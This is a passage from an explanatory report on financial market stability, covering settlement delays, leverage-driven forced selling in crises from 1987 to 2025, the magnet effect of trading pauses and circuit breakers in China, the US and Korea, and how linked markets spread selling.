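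Tokenisation could remove the delay between trade and settlement. It records ownership of an asset as a digital token on a shared ledger, so that a computer can swap the token for payment in a single step. Tokenised assets do not have to settle instantly, but when they do, there is no unsettled trade to cancel. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Modernising money and markets* that responsible adoption could strengthen financial stability.

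Undoing the $15 sale would then require a second transfer. The exchange would have to return the $15 and get the token back from the buyer, who might have sold it or moved it out of the exchange's reach. Bitcoin trading already works somewhat like this. An exchange that holds its customers' balances can reverse entries in its own books, but it cannot take back bitcoin that a buyer has withdrawn.

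Reversing transfers on a public ledger is possible but slow. In June 2016 a hacker took tens of millions of dollars' worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, from an investment fund called The DAO. About a month later, most of the network adopted software that returned the money, but a minority refused, which left two rival versions of the ledger. The operator of a private ledger could keep the power to freeze tokens or move them back, or make each transfer final only after an hour or two. Either choice brings back some of the uncertainty that worried buyers in 2010.

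If trades were final at once, the market maker that bought at $15.50 and resold at $16.50 would keep its $1 profit and could bid without fear of owing a $23.50 difference later. But it would need more cash. Under delayed settlement, a firm that buys $1 million of shares during a crash and resells them for $950,000 pays only the $50,000 difference the next day. With instant settlement, it has to pay for each purchase immediately, and if it runs out of cash, it cannot bid again until it sells something. The seller at $15 would have no remedy afterwards, so any protection would have to come from price limits that block the trade.

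## The view that the falls stayed small because they forced few borrowers to sell

The flash events of 2010 and 2014 may have done little harm because prices recovered before lenders and clearing houses had added up the losses and asked for payment. Few borrowers would then have had to close their positions in a hurry and push prices further. This view doesn't explain why the E-Mini turned upward at 2:45 pm.

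### The hour before the close

On 6 May 2010 share trading ended at 4:00 pm and the futures session ended at 4:15 pm. Prices recovered less than half an hour after the E-Mini's low, and the closing prices that determine what each futures trader owes were set at least an hour and a quarter after that low.

The roughly $152 billion of open E-Mini positions represented about 2.8 million contracts, so each one-point move in the index transferred about $138 million from one side of the market to the other. If the session had ended at the low of 1,056 instead of 1,097, the level the E-Mini reached three minutes after the pause, traders who had bet on rising prices would have owed up to $5.7 billion more by this rough calculation. The true figure would have been lower, because a clearing firm's gains on some positions offset its losses on others.

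Firms were able to manage the payments that clearing houses demanded. Staff of the CFTC and SEC found that CME's clearing house collected $4.07 billion at the end of the day for all the contracts it cleared, about $2.9 billion of it from customers' accounts and the rest from firms' own, and that every firm paid on time. The clearing houses for shares and options demanded substantially more margin on Friday morning, and their members also paid on time. The share clearing house finished its Thursday processing late, mainly because the exchanges had cancelled so many trades.

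Most small investors who had borrowed to buy shares were also some way from a margin call. With a 25% minimum margin, someone who had borrowed half the purchase price would not face a call until the shares had fallen by more than a third, and most shares fell by less than 10%.

A broker can sell a customer's shares during the day, so borrowers may not have had until the close to add collateral. Anyone who had borrowed against a share that traded at one cent was briefly far below any minimum margin requirement. The staff's figures cover payments between clearing houses and their members, so they do not show how many customers had their shares sold by brokers that afternoon. Neither the Flash Crash nor the 2014 Treasury rally, which peaked at 9:39 am, happened close enough to the end of trading to show what would follow a crash at 3:58 pm.

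### How a small loss becomes a large sale

*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) models markets in which the traders who supply liquidity depend on borrowed money. *Deciphering the Liquidity and Credit Crunch 2007–2008* (Brunnermeier, 2009) gives a numerical example. An investor buys assets worth 100 with 10 of their own money and 90 of borrowed money, and must keep a stake of at least 10%. The table shows the effects of a 5% fall in price. Its last two rows extend the example by assuming that the investor's own selling lowers the price by another 2%.

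| Stage | Assets | Debt | Own money | Own stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Price falls 5% | 95 | 90 | 5 | 5.3% |
| Investor sells 45 and repays debt | 50 | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| Price falls another 2% | 49 | 45 | 4 | 8.2% |
| Investor sells 9 and repays debt | 40 | 36 | 4 | 10% |

An investor whose assets are worth ten times their own money has to sell nine times what they lose to keep that ratio. If the assets are worth only twice their own money, the investor has to sell only as much as they lose.

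The second sale in the table is much smaller than the first, so the forced selling is fading. It might not fade in a thinner order book. If selling 45 lowered the price by 10% instead of 2%, the remaining assets would be worth 45, the amount the investor still owes, so they would have lost all their own money.

Brunnermeier calls this chain of losses and sales a loss spiral. A margin spiral adds to it when lenders respond to the fall by demanding a larger stake. If the required stake rises from 10% to 20%, the investor's remaining 5 can support assets of only 25, so the investor has to sell 70 instead of 45.

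Lenders who tighten their terms just when assets have become cheap may see a sharp fall as a sign of more sharp moves to come, or may worry that borrowers are offering them their worst assets as security. Other possible buyers may be short of money themselves, or may prefer to wait until the forced sales are over.

Whether forced selling starts depends on when the lender checks the price. If the price returns to 100 before the check, the investor has 10 of their own money again and has sold nothing. If the lender checks at 95 and the investor sells 45, a full recovery in the price lifts the remaining assets from 50 to only about 52.6. The investor ends with about 7.6 of their own money, a permanent loss of nearly a quarter.

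A modest cushion has a similar effect. An investor who started with 16 of their own money would have 11 left after the 5% fall, a stake of 11.6%, and would not have to sell.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Investors can be forced to sell even if they haven't borrowed anything. In the 1980s many American pension funds used portfolio insurance, a rule for selling index futures as the market fell to keep the fund's value above a chosen floor. In a simplified version, a fund worth 100 with a floor of 90 holds shares worth five times the gap between the two, so it starts with 50 in shares. If shares fall 5%, the fund loses 2.5 and the gap narrows to 7.5. The fund's shares are now worth 47.5, but the rule allows only 37.5, so it sells 10. Other funds with the same rule sell at the same time.

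A presidential commission led by Nicholas Brady found that portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of index futures on Monday 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6%. That nearly matches the dollar value of the mutual fund's order in 2010, but the market was far smaller in 1987. The commission also estimated that the previous week's falls meant the insurers' strategies required at least $12 billion of sales, of which they had made less than $4 billion before Monday. Traders who knew this had good reason to wait before buying.

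The 1987 crash did disrupt payments at the clearing houses. On Tuesday, the day after the crash, two large brokers waited hours for about $1.5 billion that CME's clearing house owed them. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that margins on index futures then rose in steps over several days, as a margin spiral would require.

Before trading opened on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve announced that it was ready to supply liquidity and pressed banks to keep lending to brokers. The Dow regained more than half of Monday's loss in two days but did not recover the rest until January 1989. Portfolio insurance can't explain the whole crash, because share prices also plunged in countries where few funds used it. But it shows how a rule that is sensible for one fund can produce a whole day of selling when many funds follow it.

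### The UK government bond crisis of September 2022

British pension schemes owe payments decades into the future, and the present value of those payments rises when interest rates fall. To offset this, many schemes invest in liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to buy long-dated gilts (UK government bonds). The borrowing makes the funds lose money faster when gilt prices fall.

On 23 September 2022 the UK government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Gilt yields rose by more than 100 basis points in four days (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024, *What caused the LDI crisis?*). A rise of that size cuts the price of a 20-year gilt by about 20%. The funds' lenders demanded more collateral, so the funds had to sell gilts quickly to raise cash (Pinter, 2023, *2022 Gilt Market Crisis*).

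LDI funds held about £300 billion of assets at the start of the month. Pinter and colleagues estimate that the funds sold roughly £25 billion of gilts in the five weeks after the announcement, 30% of it in the first five days. In an earlier analysis, Pinter estimated sales of £36 billion in three weeks. Central Banking's *BoE paper explores 'anatomy' of gilts crisis* reports that Pinter attributed 70% of the sales in that earlier analysis to three firms.

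The effect of forced selling is usually hard to separate from the effect of the news. Pinter and colleagues compared gilts with similar maturities that LDI funds held in different amounts. The tax cuts should have affected these gilts almost equally. At the peak of the crisis, the gilts that the funds held heavily had fallen about 7% further than the others. The summary of the full study, *Fire sales of safe assets* (2024), puts the difference nearer 10%. Both versions attribute about half of the total fall in gilt prices to the funds' selling.

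The pension schemes had the money to prevent these sales. The funds' debt never exceeded 15% to 20% of the combined assets of the funds and the schemes that owned them. Pinter and colleagues illustrate the problem with a scheme that has £100 and puts £30 of it into an LDI fund, which borrows £120 and buys £150 of gilts. If gilts fall by 20%, the fund's gilts are worth £120, all of which it owes to its lenders. The scheme still has £70 elsewhere, but its trustees may need days to approve a transfer, and the lenders won't wait. Funds that pooled money from several schemes had more people to consult. By the end of October, these pooled funds had sold about 11 percentage points more of their gilts than funds with a single owner, after allowing for differences in their balance sheets.

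Traders needed only minutes to check their data and start buying again in 2010, but trustees needed days in 2022, while losses kept growing.

Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament that 30-year gilt yields fell 20 basis points on the morning of 27 September, and that the Bank heard the funds might be able to sell in a more orderly way at that level. By evening, yields had risen 67 basis points from the morning, and fund managers warned the Bank that several funds would probably soon owe more than they owned.

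The next day the Bank began buying long-dated gilts. Professional Pensions' *Bank of England says lessons must be learned from LDI crisis* reports that 30-year yields fell by more than 100 basis points that day. The Bank bought about £19 billion of gilts by 14 October, mostly from LDI fund managers, as Cunliffe later told MPs in a letter quoted by Pensions Expert.

Bandera and Stevens (2024), in *Stable gilts and stable prices*, found that the purchases stabilised the market without materially weakening the Bank's fight against inflation. But long-dated yields climbed again in the second week of October, and returned to about their level before the announcement only late in the month, after the government had dropped most of the tax cuts.

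### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Crypto exchanges give borrowers almost no time before selling their positions. Much of the trading is in perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date that let a trader take a large position with a small deposit. Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, reports that some exchanges allow positions of up to 125 times the deposit, compared with about 10 to 15 times for index futures at CME. Crypto exchanges never close, and their computers sell (liquidate) a position as soon as its deposit runs too low.

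For example, a trader who puts down $1,000 to buy $10,000 of bitcoin will lose the whole deposit if the price falls 10%, so the exchange might sell the bitcoin once the price has fallen 9%. If there are so few bids that it sells for 12% less than the trader paid, the loss is $1,200 and someone else has to cover the extra $200. The exchange's insurance fund pays first. If that runs out, the exchange closes the positions of traders who had made a profit and uses part of that profit to cover the rest, a process called auto-deleveraging.

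At 4:50 pm New York time on Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. White notes in *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown* that traditional markets had already closed. Bitcoin fell more than 14%, from that day's high of $122,574 to as low as $104,783. CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations* reports that a smaller coin, ATOM, briefly fell from $4 to a tenth of a cent on Binance, the largest crypto exchange.

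FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) reports that exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions in roughly a day. Amberdata's *$3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* gives a lower total of $9.9 billion by the early hours of Saturday, including $6.9 billion within 40 minutes. Galaxy, a crypto finance company, found that the value of all open crypto futures fell 30% overnight, from $207.6 billion to $146.1 billion.

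Liquidity also fell sharply. FTI reports that the quantity of bitcoin on offer at the best prices fell by more than 90% on important exchanges. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) estimated that the average number of traders effectively supplying liquidity in each coin fell from about nine to fewer than three within three hours.

FTI describes the crash as a margin-driven spiral, and one of its examples strongly supports this. Many traders used USDe, a token designed to be worth one dollar, as their deposit. On Binance it fell to around 65 cents while staying much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Because Binance valued deposits at its own prices, it marked these traders' deposits down by about a third and liquidated positions that would have survived at other exchanges' prices.

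*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026), the best measurement of the spiral, found it surprisingly weak. Using public trading records from another exchange, Hyperliquid, it estimated that each dollar of forced selling caused only 10 to 20 cents more. At 20 cents, an initial dollar leads to $1.25 of forced selling in all, compared with $5 at 80 cents. About 88% of the forced selling after the crash began came within 30 minutes, so the tariff news seems to have hit many fragile positions almost at once, with little need for a long chain reaction.

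The study is limited evidence about the whole market for two reasons. Hyperliquid has a backstop fund that takes over failing positions without selling them through the order book. The fund absorbed 63% of the forced sales overall, and $576 million of the $641 million in the worst minute, which kept the feedback low. The study also covers only feedback within Hyperliquid, but a fall there could lower prices on Binance and cause liquidations on that exchange too.

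No central bank stepped in. The selling ended once most of the fragile positions had gone and the exchanges had passed some of the losses to winning traders. On Hyperliquid, auto-deleveraging closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. Chitra calculates that it took at least $45 million more from winning traders than was needed to cover the shortfall. Some of those traders had been using the closed positions as hedges and lost that protection.

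Bitcoin soon recovered less than half of its fall, rebounding to about $112,500 according to CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin's whipsaw to $105k wipes out $7B in leveraged positions*. Bilanz's *Bitcoin ein Jahr nach dem Crash* (2026) reports that it was still more than 30% below its record high a year later. That figure also reflects a year of other news, so it is weak evidence of the liquidations' effect.

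### The yen's jump in January 2019

Early on 3 January 2019, with Japan on holiday and few traders at work anywhere, the dollar fell from nearly ¥109 to below ¥105 within minutes. The yen rose even further against the Australian dollar and the Turkish lira. Apple had warned of weak sales about an hour earlier. Investors often buy yen when they are nervous, so the warning might justify some move into the currency, but hardly one of that size.

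Many Japanese retail investors had borrowed yen to hold currencies with higher interest rates. Japanese brokers could let them hold positions worth up to 25 times their deposit, and at that limit a 4% fall wipes out the deposit. The brokers' systems closed losing positions automatically, so the investors could not wait for a recovery. Closing the positions meant buying yen, which pushed the yen up further.

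Yet the dollar was soon back above ¥107, and it ended the following day above ¥108, without any central bank intervening. Forced selling probably made the yen's jump larger, and it left the people whose positions the brokers had closed with permanent losses, but it did not keep the dollar down. The most likely reason is that retail positions were small compared with the whole currency market, so the forced trades ran out quickly, and banks and funds elsewhere were under no pressure themselves and could take the other side.

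### Whether these were a different kind of event

One objection is that the falls of 1987, 2022 and 2025 show nothing about flash events, because bad news or high valuations would have pushed prices down and kept them there even without forced sellers. That explanation is probably right for much of each fall, since bad news such as a tariff threat still applied the next morning.

The gilt study answers the reply for about half of the fall in 2022. The news gave investors no reason to mark down one 20-year gilt much more than another, so the extra discount on gilts that LDI funds held was a price move without news, like the worst of the E-Mini's fall. It still lasted for days, because the sellers had to keep selling and the pension schemes could not send money in time. Calling it a different kind of event because it lasted would make the view true by definition.

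The yen case counts against a stronger version of the view, in which prices recover only if nobody is forced to sell. Recovery depends on how much forced selling a fall sets off compared with how much money unforced buyers can bring before the next round of margin calls. Both conditions were favourable in 2010, because clearing houses settled up after the close and futures deposits were large enough to cover a fast 5% fall. Such a fall takes three-quarters of the deposit on a position worth 15 times that deposit, and all of it on a position worth 20 times. A crypto exchange would have closed the larger position before the E-Mini's five-second pause began.

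Another problem with this view is that a quick recovery prevents forced sales as well as being helped by their absence. The order of events in 2010 suggests that the recovery prevented forced sales. Prices began to rise before any end-of-day margin calls could have gone out, so something else must have started the recovery, and the lack of forced selling then allowed it to continue.

Borrowers can also sell heavily without starting a spiral. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) cited market intelligence that hedge funds cutting their borrowing had contributed to a rise in French government bond yields. The gilt market kept working well, and little of the stress spread to other countries' bonds. But many of these funds hold similar positions in several countries, so a larger shock could make them all sell together. The Bank also judged that their borrowing was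 still high.

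## Whether trading pauses calm prices or hasten the fall

A trading pause gives buyers time to arrive and forced sellers time to find money, but it also locks in anyone who still wants to sell. Investors who expect a long pause may sell before it starts, and their selling may trigger it. Economists disagree about which effect is larger, and the answer depends heavily on how a pause starts and how long it lasts.

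### The American rules today

Since the Flash Crash, American exchanges have put a price band around each share under the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan, which became permanent in 2019. The plan centres the band on a reference price, which is the average price of the share's trades over the previous five minutes. The band normally extends 5% above and below the reference price for companies in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indexes and for some ETFs, and 10% for most other shares. Shares priced at $3 or less have wider bands, and the 5% bands double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

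Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $50 over the last five minutes, so the band runs from $47.50 to $52.50. The order book is thin again, with bids for only 1,000 shares before the next bid at $45. Someone sends the same market order to sell 3,500 shares.

1. The first 1,000 shares sell at $49.50 or more.
2. The bid at $45 lies outside the band, so nobody can sell to it. An exchange that reprices such orders will offer the other 2,500 shares at $47.50, the bottom of the band.
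3. That offer starts a 15-second "limit state". If buyers take all the shares at $47.50, or the seller cancels, normal trading resumes.
4. If some of the offer remains after 15 seconds, the company's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five minutes.

A buyer at $47.50 saves the seller $6,250 compared with a sale at $45, and no pause is needed.

The price band follows the average price down, so it stops sudden jumps but not steady declines. A share that loses 1% every minute stays only 2% or 3% below its recent average, so it could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without touching a 5% band. In a study of the plan's early years, SEC staff found many limit states and pauses in the shares of smaller companies. Across all shares, a large proportion of limit states and pauses came at the start of the trading day.

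A separate rule stops all American share trading when the S&P 500 falls far enough below its previous close. A 7% fall stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall stops it for another 15, unless the threshold is reached at or after 3:25 pm. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. These thresholds began as a trial in 2013, and the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) made them permanent.

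The market-wide circuit breaker does not appear to have stopped trading since March 2020. On 5 November 2026, a fall in technology shares took the S&P 500 down 4.36% (Stevenson, 2026, *How midterm stock market rout compares with previous crashes*). The index would have had to fall about another 2.8% from there to reach the first threshold. A smaller fall followed on 20 November (Associated Press, 2026, *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative*).

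At its low on 6 May 2010, the S&P 500 was about 8.6% below its previous close, so the present rule would have stopped all share trading at roughly 2:45 pm. That would have prevented the trades in Accenture at one cent at 2:47. Trading would have resumed at about 3:00, by which time most share prices had recovered without a market-wide pause.

### Why investors might sell before a pause

Economists call a threshold's pull on prices the magnet effect. Kim (2026), in *The Ex-ante Effects of Circuit Breakers*, credits Subrahmanyam with the first theoretical model of circuit breakers, published in 1994. In that model, investors who would prefer to spread their trades over time trade earlier when a pause might stop them from trading later. The extra volume moves the price further and can push it to the threshold.

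In a simplified example, a fund wants to sell 100,000 shares today in two batches. Each batch sells at a discount of one cent a share for every 1,000 shares in it, and the price recovers between batches. Two batches of 50,000 cost the fund $50,000 in discounts, half as much as selling everything at once. But if a pause arrives before the second batch, the fund expects to lose $2 on each share it still holds. The first batch with the lowest average cost is then 100,000 ÷ (2 − chance of a pause) shares.

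| Chance of a pause before the second batch | Shares in the first batch | Discount on those shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50,000 | $0.50 |
| 20% | 55,600 | $0.56 |
| 50% | 66,700 | $0.67 |
| 80% | 83,300 | $0.83 |

The effect strengthens near the threshold for two reasons. First, a rise in the chance of a pause brings forward more trading when a pause is already likely. A rise from zero to 20% brings forward 5,600 shares, while a rise from 50% to 80% brings forward 16,600. Second, the chance of a pause changes fastest near the threshold. A half-point fall in the index makes a pause much more likely when the threshold is one point away, but hardly changes the chance when it is six points away.

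*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result in a model without a large seller. The model has two groups of investors who disagree about how well shares will do. The optimists borrow to hold more shares, and they can normally sell bit by bit as the price falls. They can't sell during a pause, and the price might be far lower when trading resumes. To be sure of repaying their lenders, they have to sell enough shares to clear their debts before the pause begins. The only investors left to buy those shares are the pessimists, who will pay less for them.

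Everyone in the model can foresee this, so the price starts falling before the pause. Say a share would trade at $97 if optimists could go on borrowing and at $90 if a pause forced them to stop. When the chance of a pause rises from 10% to 50%, the share loses about $2.80, even with no news about the company. Small pieces of news therefore move the price more as the threshold gets closer. Chen, Petukhov and Wang pointed out in an earlier draft (2017) that the extra volatility alone makes the market more likely to hit the threshold.

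Chen and colleagues isolated the circuit breaker's effect by comparing the same model market with and without one, according to MIT Sloan, where Chen teaches. The breaker generally lowered prices in the model. The team also found that American index futures changed as the model predicted when prices approached the threshold for a halt. According to Kim, the breaker in the model hurts optimistic investors and helps pessimistic ones, so its overall effect depends on the mix of investors.

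The model does not include faulty data, order books that run out of bids, or trading programs that need a person to restart them. Those were the main problems a pause might have solved in 2010. The model therefore explains well how a pause can do harm, but leaves out much of the good a pause might do in a flash event.

### China's four days with a market-wide breaker

The most famous example of the magnet effect came from China in January 2016. A new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300, an index of large companies, moved by 5%, and closed the market for the day when it moved by 7%. On Monday 4 January, the first day of the new rule, the index had fallen 5% soon after 1:10 pm, and it reached 7% about six minutes after trading resumed. On Thursday 7 January it fell 5% within a quarter of an hour of the opening and reached 7% about two minutes after the pause ended.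 The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

The two thresholds were unusually close, only two percentage points apart. After the first pause, traders knew that a further fall of that size would keep them from trading until the next day. In the United States, the first two thresholds are six points apart, and reaching the second stops trading for only 15 minutes.

*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concluded that the pauses failed to stabilise the market, added to volatility and delayed price discovery, the process by which trading brings prices into line with the news. Statistical tests for the magnet effect gave more mixed results. Jian and colleagues (2020), whose work Kim summarises, found that sudden jumps in Chinese index futures became more common near the threshold, but volatility and the chance of an ordinary fall did not rise significantly.

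*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a few shares that rose to the daily price ceiling set by Chinese exchanges while the rest of the market was collapsing. On one measure, the pull towards the ceiling became six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of the breaker's threshold. Buyers were probably hurrying to get these shares before the whole market shut. That fits the theory well, but the result comes from a small group of shares.

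The breaker probably made the falls on both days worse, but it was not their only cause. Investors were also worried about a weaker yuan and the coming end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The Shanghai Composite, another Chinese index, lost more than 5% on 11 January, after the breaker was removed.

### The four American pauses of March 2020

As the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the American market-wide breaker stopped trading four times in eight trading days. Each pause came at the 7% threshold.

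| Date in March 2020 | Start of the pause | S&P 500 change at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | −5.2% |

On three of the four days the index closed below the level at which the pause had begun, so those days cannot show that a pause ends a fall. They do not show that the pauses failed either. The pandemic gave investors good reason to think shares were worth less, so nobody should expect a 15-minute pause to have brought prices back.

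They also provide little evidence about the magnet effect. On 16 March, share prices had dropped overnight and reached the threshold within about a second of the opening, so nobody on the stock exchanges had time to sell ahead of the pause. 18 March was the only day when traders had several hours to watch prices approach the threshold.

A working group of exchanges and trading firms judged that the pauses had calmed the market without causing harm, and the SEC drew on the group's work when it made the rules permanent. The group had much better data than outsiders, but it had no comparable days when the pause rules were not in force, and the exchanges were assessing a safeguard they run themselves.

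### South Korea's ten pauses in 2026

South Korea has far more recent experience of market-wide pauses than the United States. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), if the KOSPI, the main share index, stays down at least 8% for a minute, trading stops for 20 minutes and reopens with a ten-minute auction. The same happens at 15%, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

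The KOSPI triggered the breaker six times between 2000 and 2025. NewsTomato's *코스피·코스닥, 미 기술주 한파에 급락…동반 서킷브레이커* (2026) counted the tenth pause of 2026 on 15 October. The thresholds have not changed since 2015, so the magnet effect alone cannot explain the sudden increase. Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026) reports that brokerages blamed borrowed money and new leveraged ETFs, which multiply the daily gains and losses of Samsung Electronics or SK hynix shares. Five of the first seven pauses of the year came after those funds were listed in late May.

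Financial News also found that the KOSPI had risen on the day after nine of the first 12 pauses. This is weak evidence that pauses help, because a fair coin would come up heads at least nine times in 12 about 7% of the time, and large falls often lead to a rebound even without a pause. On 7 July the index regained part of the 8% fall that triggered the pause and closed 4.9% down, but it lost another 5.4% the next day, so whether the pause seems to have helped depends on which day's closing price one uses.

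Korea also has a milder safeguard called a sidecar. When index futures move sharply for a minute, it suspends computer-driven orders in that direction for five minutes, while other orders continue. Sidecars had taken effect 72 times by 30 July, according to *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026). On 28 and 29 July, prices kept falling after a sidecar until the market-wide breaker stopped trading. Critics told Lee that investors may rush to place orders before a sidecar starts, and that orders build up during the five minutes, then arrive all at once. The economist Shin Se-don replied that shares had become overpriced and would have fallen anyway.

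Kim tested the magnet effect with minute-by-minute prices for futures on Korea's two main share indexes from August 2015 to May 2025. Even without a magnet effect, a market 1% above a threshold is more likely to reach it than one 5% above. Kim therefore tested whether the price became more likely to fall in the next minute as it got closer to the threshold. Without the effect, distance from the threshold should make no difference to that likelihood.

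In both markets, falls became more likely and volatility rose as prices approached the threshold. In the KOSDAQ, the market for smaller companies, these effects grew especially fast in the last 1% before the threshold, and spreads widened. Sudden jumps also became more common in the KOSDAQ, but in the KOSPI they did so only when Kim used a looser definition of a jump. Average returns rose near the threshold even though falls were more frequent, which suggests that the increases were larger. Someone who sold early to avoid a pause may often have sold for too little.

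These results support the magnet effect but cannot prove it. Prices came close to the threshold on very few days, mainly in the crises of 2020 and 2024, when investors had other reasons to keep selling. The futures also have their own price limits at 8%, 15% and 20%, so the study cannot separate the effect of those limits from that of the stock market's circuit breaker.

Kim's results agree with most earlier research. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) reviewed 33 studies published between 1997 and 2019 and found that 21 supported the magnet effect. But the count combines studies of trading pauses with studies of daily price limits, and those limits may trap sellers for much longer than a few minutes.

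### What happens after a pause

Pauses in single shares are far more common than market-wide ones, so researchers can study many more of them. Studies reach different results partly because they measure different things.

Studies disagree most about volatility. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, used Nasdaq order-book records to study the pauses that American exchanges introduced after the Flash Crash, and found that volatility increased after a pause. But a 2020 working paper from ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, found lower volatility after pauses on European exchanges. Park (2023), another study that Kim summarises, also found that single-share pauses reduced volatility in Korea. Different triggers may explain some of the disagreement. The early American pauses began only after a 10% move within five minutes, while many European exchanges stop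 trading after smaller moves, which may leave less uncertainty behind.

Hautsch and Horvath's study and the ESMA paper both find wider spreads, and so higher trading costs, after a pause. A market maker who has just seen the price move by 10% has good reason to charge more, so the wider spreads may be due to the price move rather than the pause.

Hautsch and Horvath also found that pauses improved price discovery, which can happen even as volatility rises. If a share worth $40 pauses at $36 and soon after trades at $39.50, that rise counts as volatility even though it makes the price more accurate. Park found the opposite combination in Korea, where prices were calmer but took longer to reflect news. A regulator who wants steady prices and one who wants accurate prices could therefore judge the same pause differently.

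There is less evidence on depth, although it matters most to large sellers and can stay low after the spread has recovered, as it did in the E-Mini in 2010.

### Why paused and unpaused shares are hard to compare

Trading in a share pauses because something unusual is already happening to it, so high volatility after a pause does not show that the pause did harm. It has to be compared with the volatility of shares that fell just as far before the rule existed. Suppose volatility is three times its normal level in the ten minutes after a pause. If the earlier shares' volatility was four times normal, the pause may have helped. If it was twice normal, the pause may have done damage, or the paused shares may have had worse news.

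Hautsch and Horvath dealt with this by using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group of shares with the change over the same period in a similar group that the rule does not affect. American exchanges made such comparisons easier by applying new safeguards to large companies first and smaller ones later. But shares in large and small companies behave differently in a crisis, and regulators were changing other rules at about the same time, including the one on stub quotes.

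Comparing shares that just reached the threshold with shares that just missed it would not isolate the effect of a pause, because the magnet effect would change both groups. A 10.1% fall and a 9.9% fall are nearly the same size, and only the first sets off a pause, but sellers who feared a pause would have pushed down both shares. Hautsch and Horvath found that the existence of the rule changed how traders behaved in advance, so a share that never pauses does not reliably show how shares trade in a market without pauses.

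Market-wide circuit breakers are even harder to assess because no shares in the same country keep trading for comparison. China, the United States and Korea have had only a few dozen such pauses in total, many of them days apart in the same crisis.

### Triggers that give sellers less reason to hurry

The magnet effect depends on a pause that traders can see coming and that lasts long enough to hurt them. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes a trigger based on volatility instead of a fixed price. In its model, this weakens the magnet effect because sellers no longer need to trade before the price reaches a particular level.

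In 2010, the E-Mini's Stop Logic gave sellers little reason to rush to trade before a pause. Its trigger depended on stop-loss orders that other traders could not see, and missing five seconds of trading does almost no harm to an ordinary seller. The current price bands for single shares also give sellers less reason to rush than China's breaker did, because the bands move with the price and a pause normally lasts five minutes.

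A less predictable trigger will also deter some arbitrageurs from buying. An arbitrageur who buys a falling share and sells futures against it needs to know that both markets will stay open long enough to complete the trade, which is impossible if a pause could come at any moment.

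## What happens when one market pauses and linked markets keep trading

A trading pause usually covers one exchange, one product or one country, so traders can often buy or sell nearly the same thing elsewhere. On 6 May 2010, the E-Mini stopped for five seconds while shares kept trading, and the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while rival exchanges did not. Whether pausing only one market helps or does damage depends on how orders and prices pass between markets.

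### Tight and loose links

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied accidents at nuclear plants and other hazardous systems in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Hidden Cove quotes his description of tight coupling as "no slack or buffer or give between two items". When one part of a tightly coupled system fails, the effects reach the next before anyone can step in. In a loosely coupled system, people have time to delay a step or find a substitute. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, summarises the theory as saying that major accidents become almost inevitable when a system is both tightly coupled and so complex that no operator can foresee what an action will lead to.

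Min and Borch (2021) argue in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* that automated markets meet both conditions. They base this on documents, 189 interviews with people in the industry and fieldwork at a trading firm.

Their description fits arbitrage between futures, ETFs and shares, where programs react within milliseconds. It also fits the currency market, where Sinclair reports that sterling's fall in October 2016 began on several trading venues within microseconds, too fast for a person to intervene.

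Links that depend on payments are often looser because the payments come later. Clearing houses collected the E-Mini's losses after the close, so prices had more than an hour to recover from the 2010 plunge before anyone owed money on it. Funds also normally wait until the end of the day to exchange ETF shares for the underlying basket. A firm that buys a cheap ETF at 9:35 am may therefore have to hold it for hours, and it needs something to sell against the ETF in the meantime.

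### How a link spreads the selling

Tight links between markets bring in buyers, as well as creating the danger that Perrow's theory of accidents emphasizes. In the Grossman and Miller model, a sale to nine market makers lowered the price by ten cents. If a linked market has another nine, and arbitrage between the two markets costs nothing, all 18 share the sale and the price falls by only about 5.3 cents, but it falls in both markets. Cutting the link would prevent the fall in the second market and nearly double it in the first.

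During the 2010 Flash Crash, opportunistic traders in the E-Mini, many of them probably arbitrageurs, absorbed far more of the selling than high-frequency traders and market makers did. An arbitrageur who bought futures would normally have sold shares or ETFs against them, so stock investors ended up absorbing some of the futures selling.

Arbitrage can carry the recovery back in the same way, but only while arbitrageurs are willing to trade in both markets.

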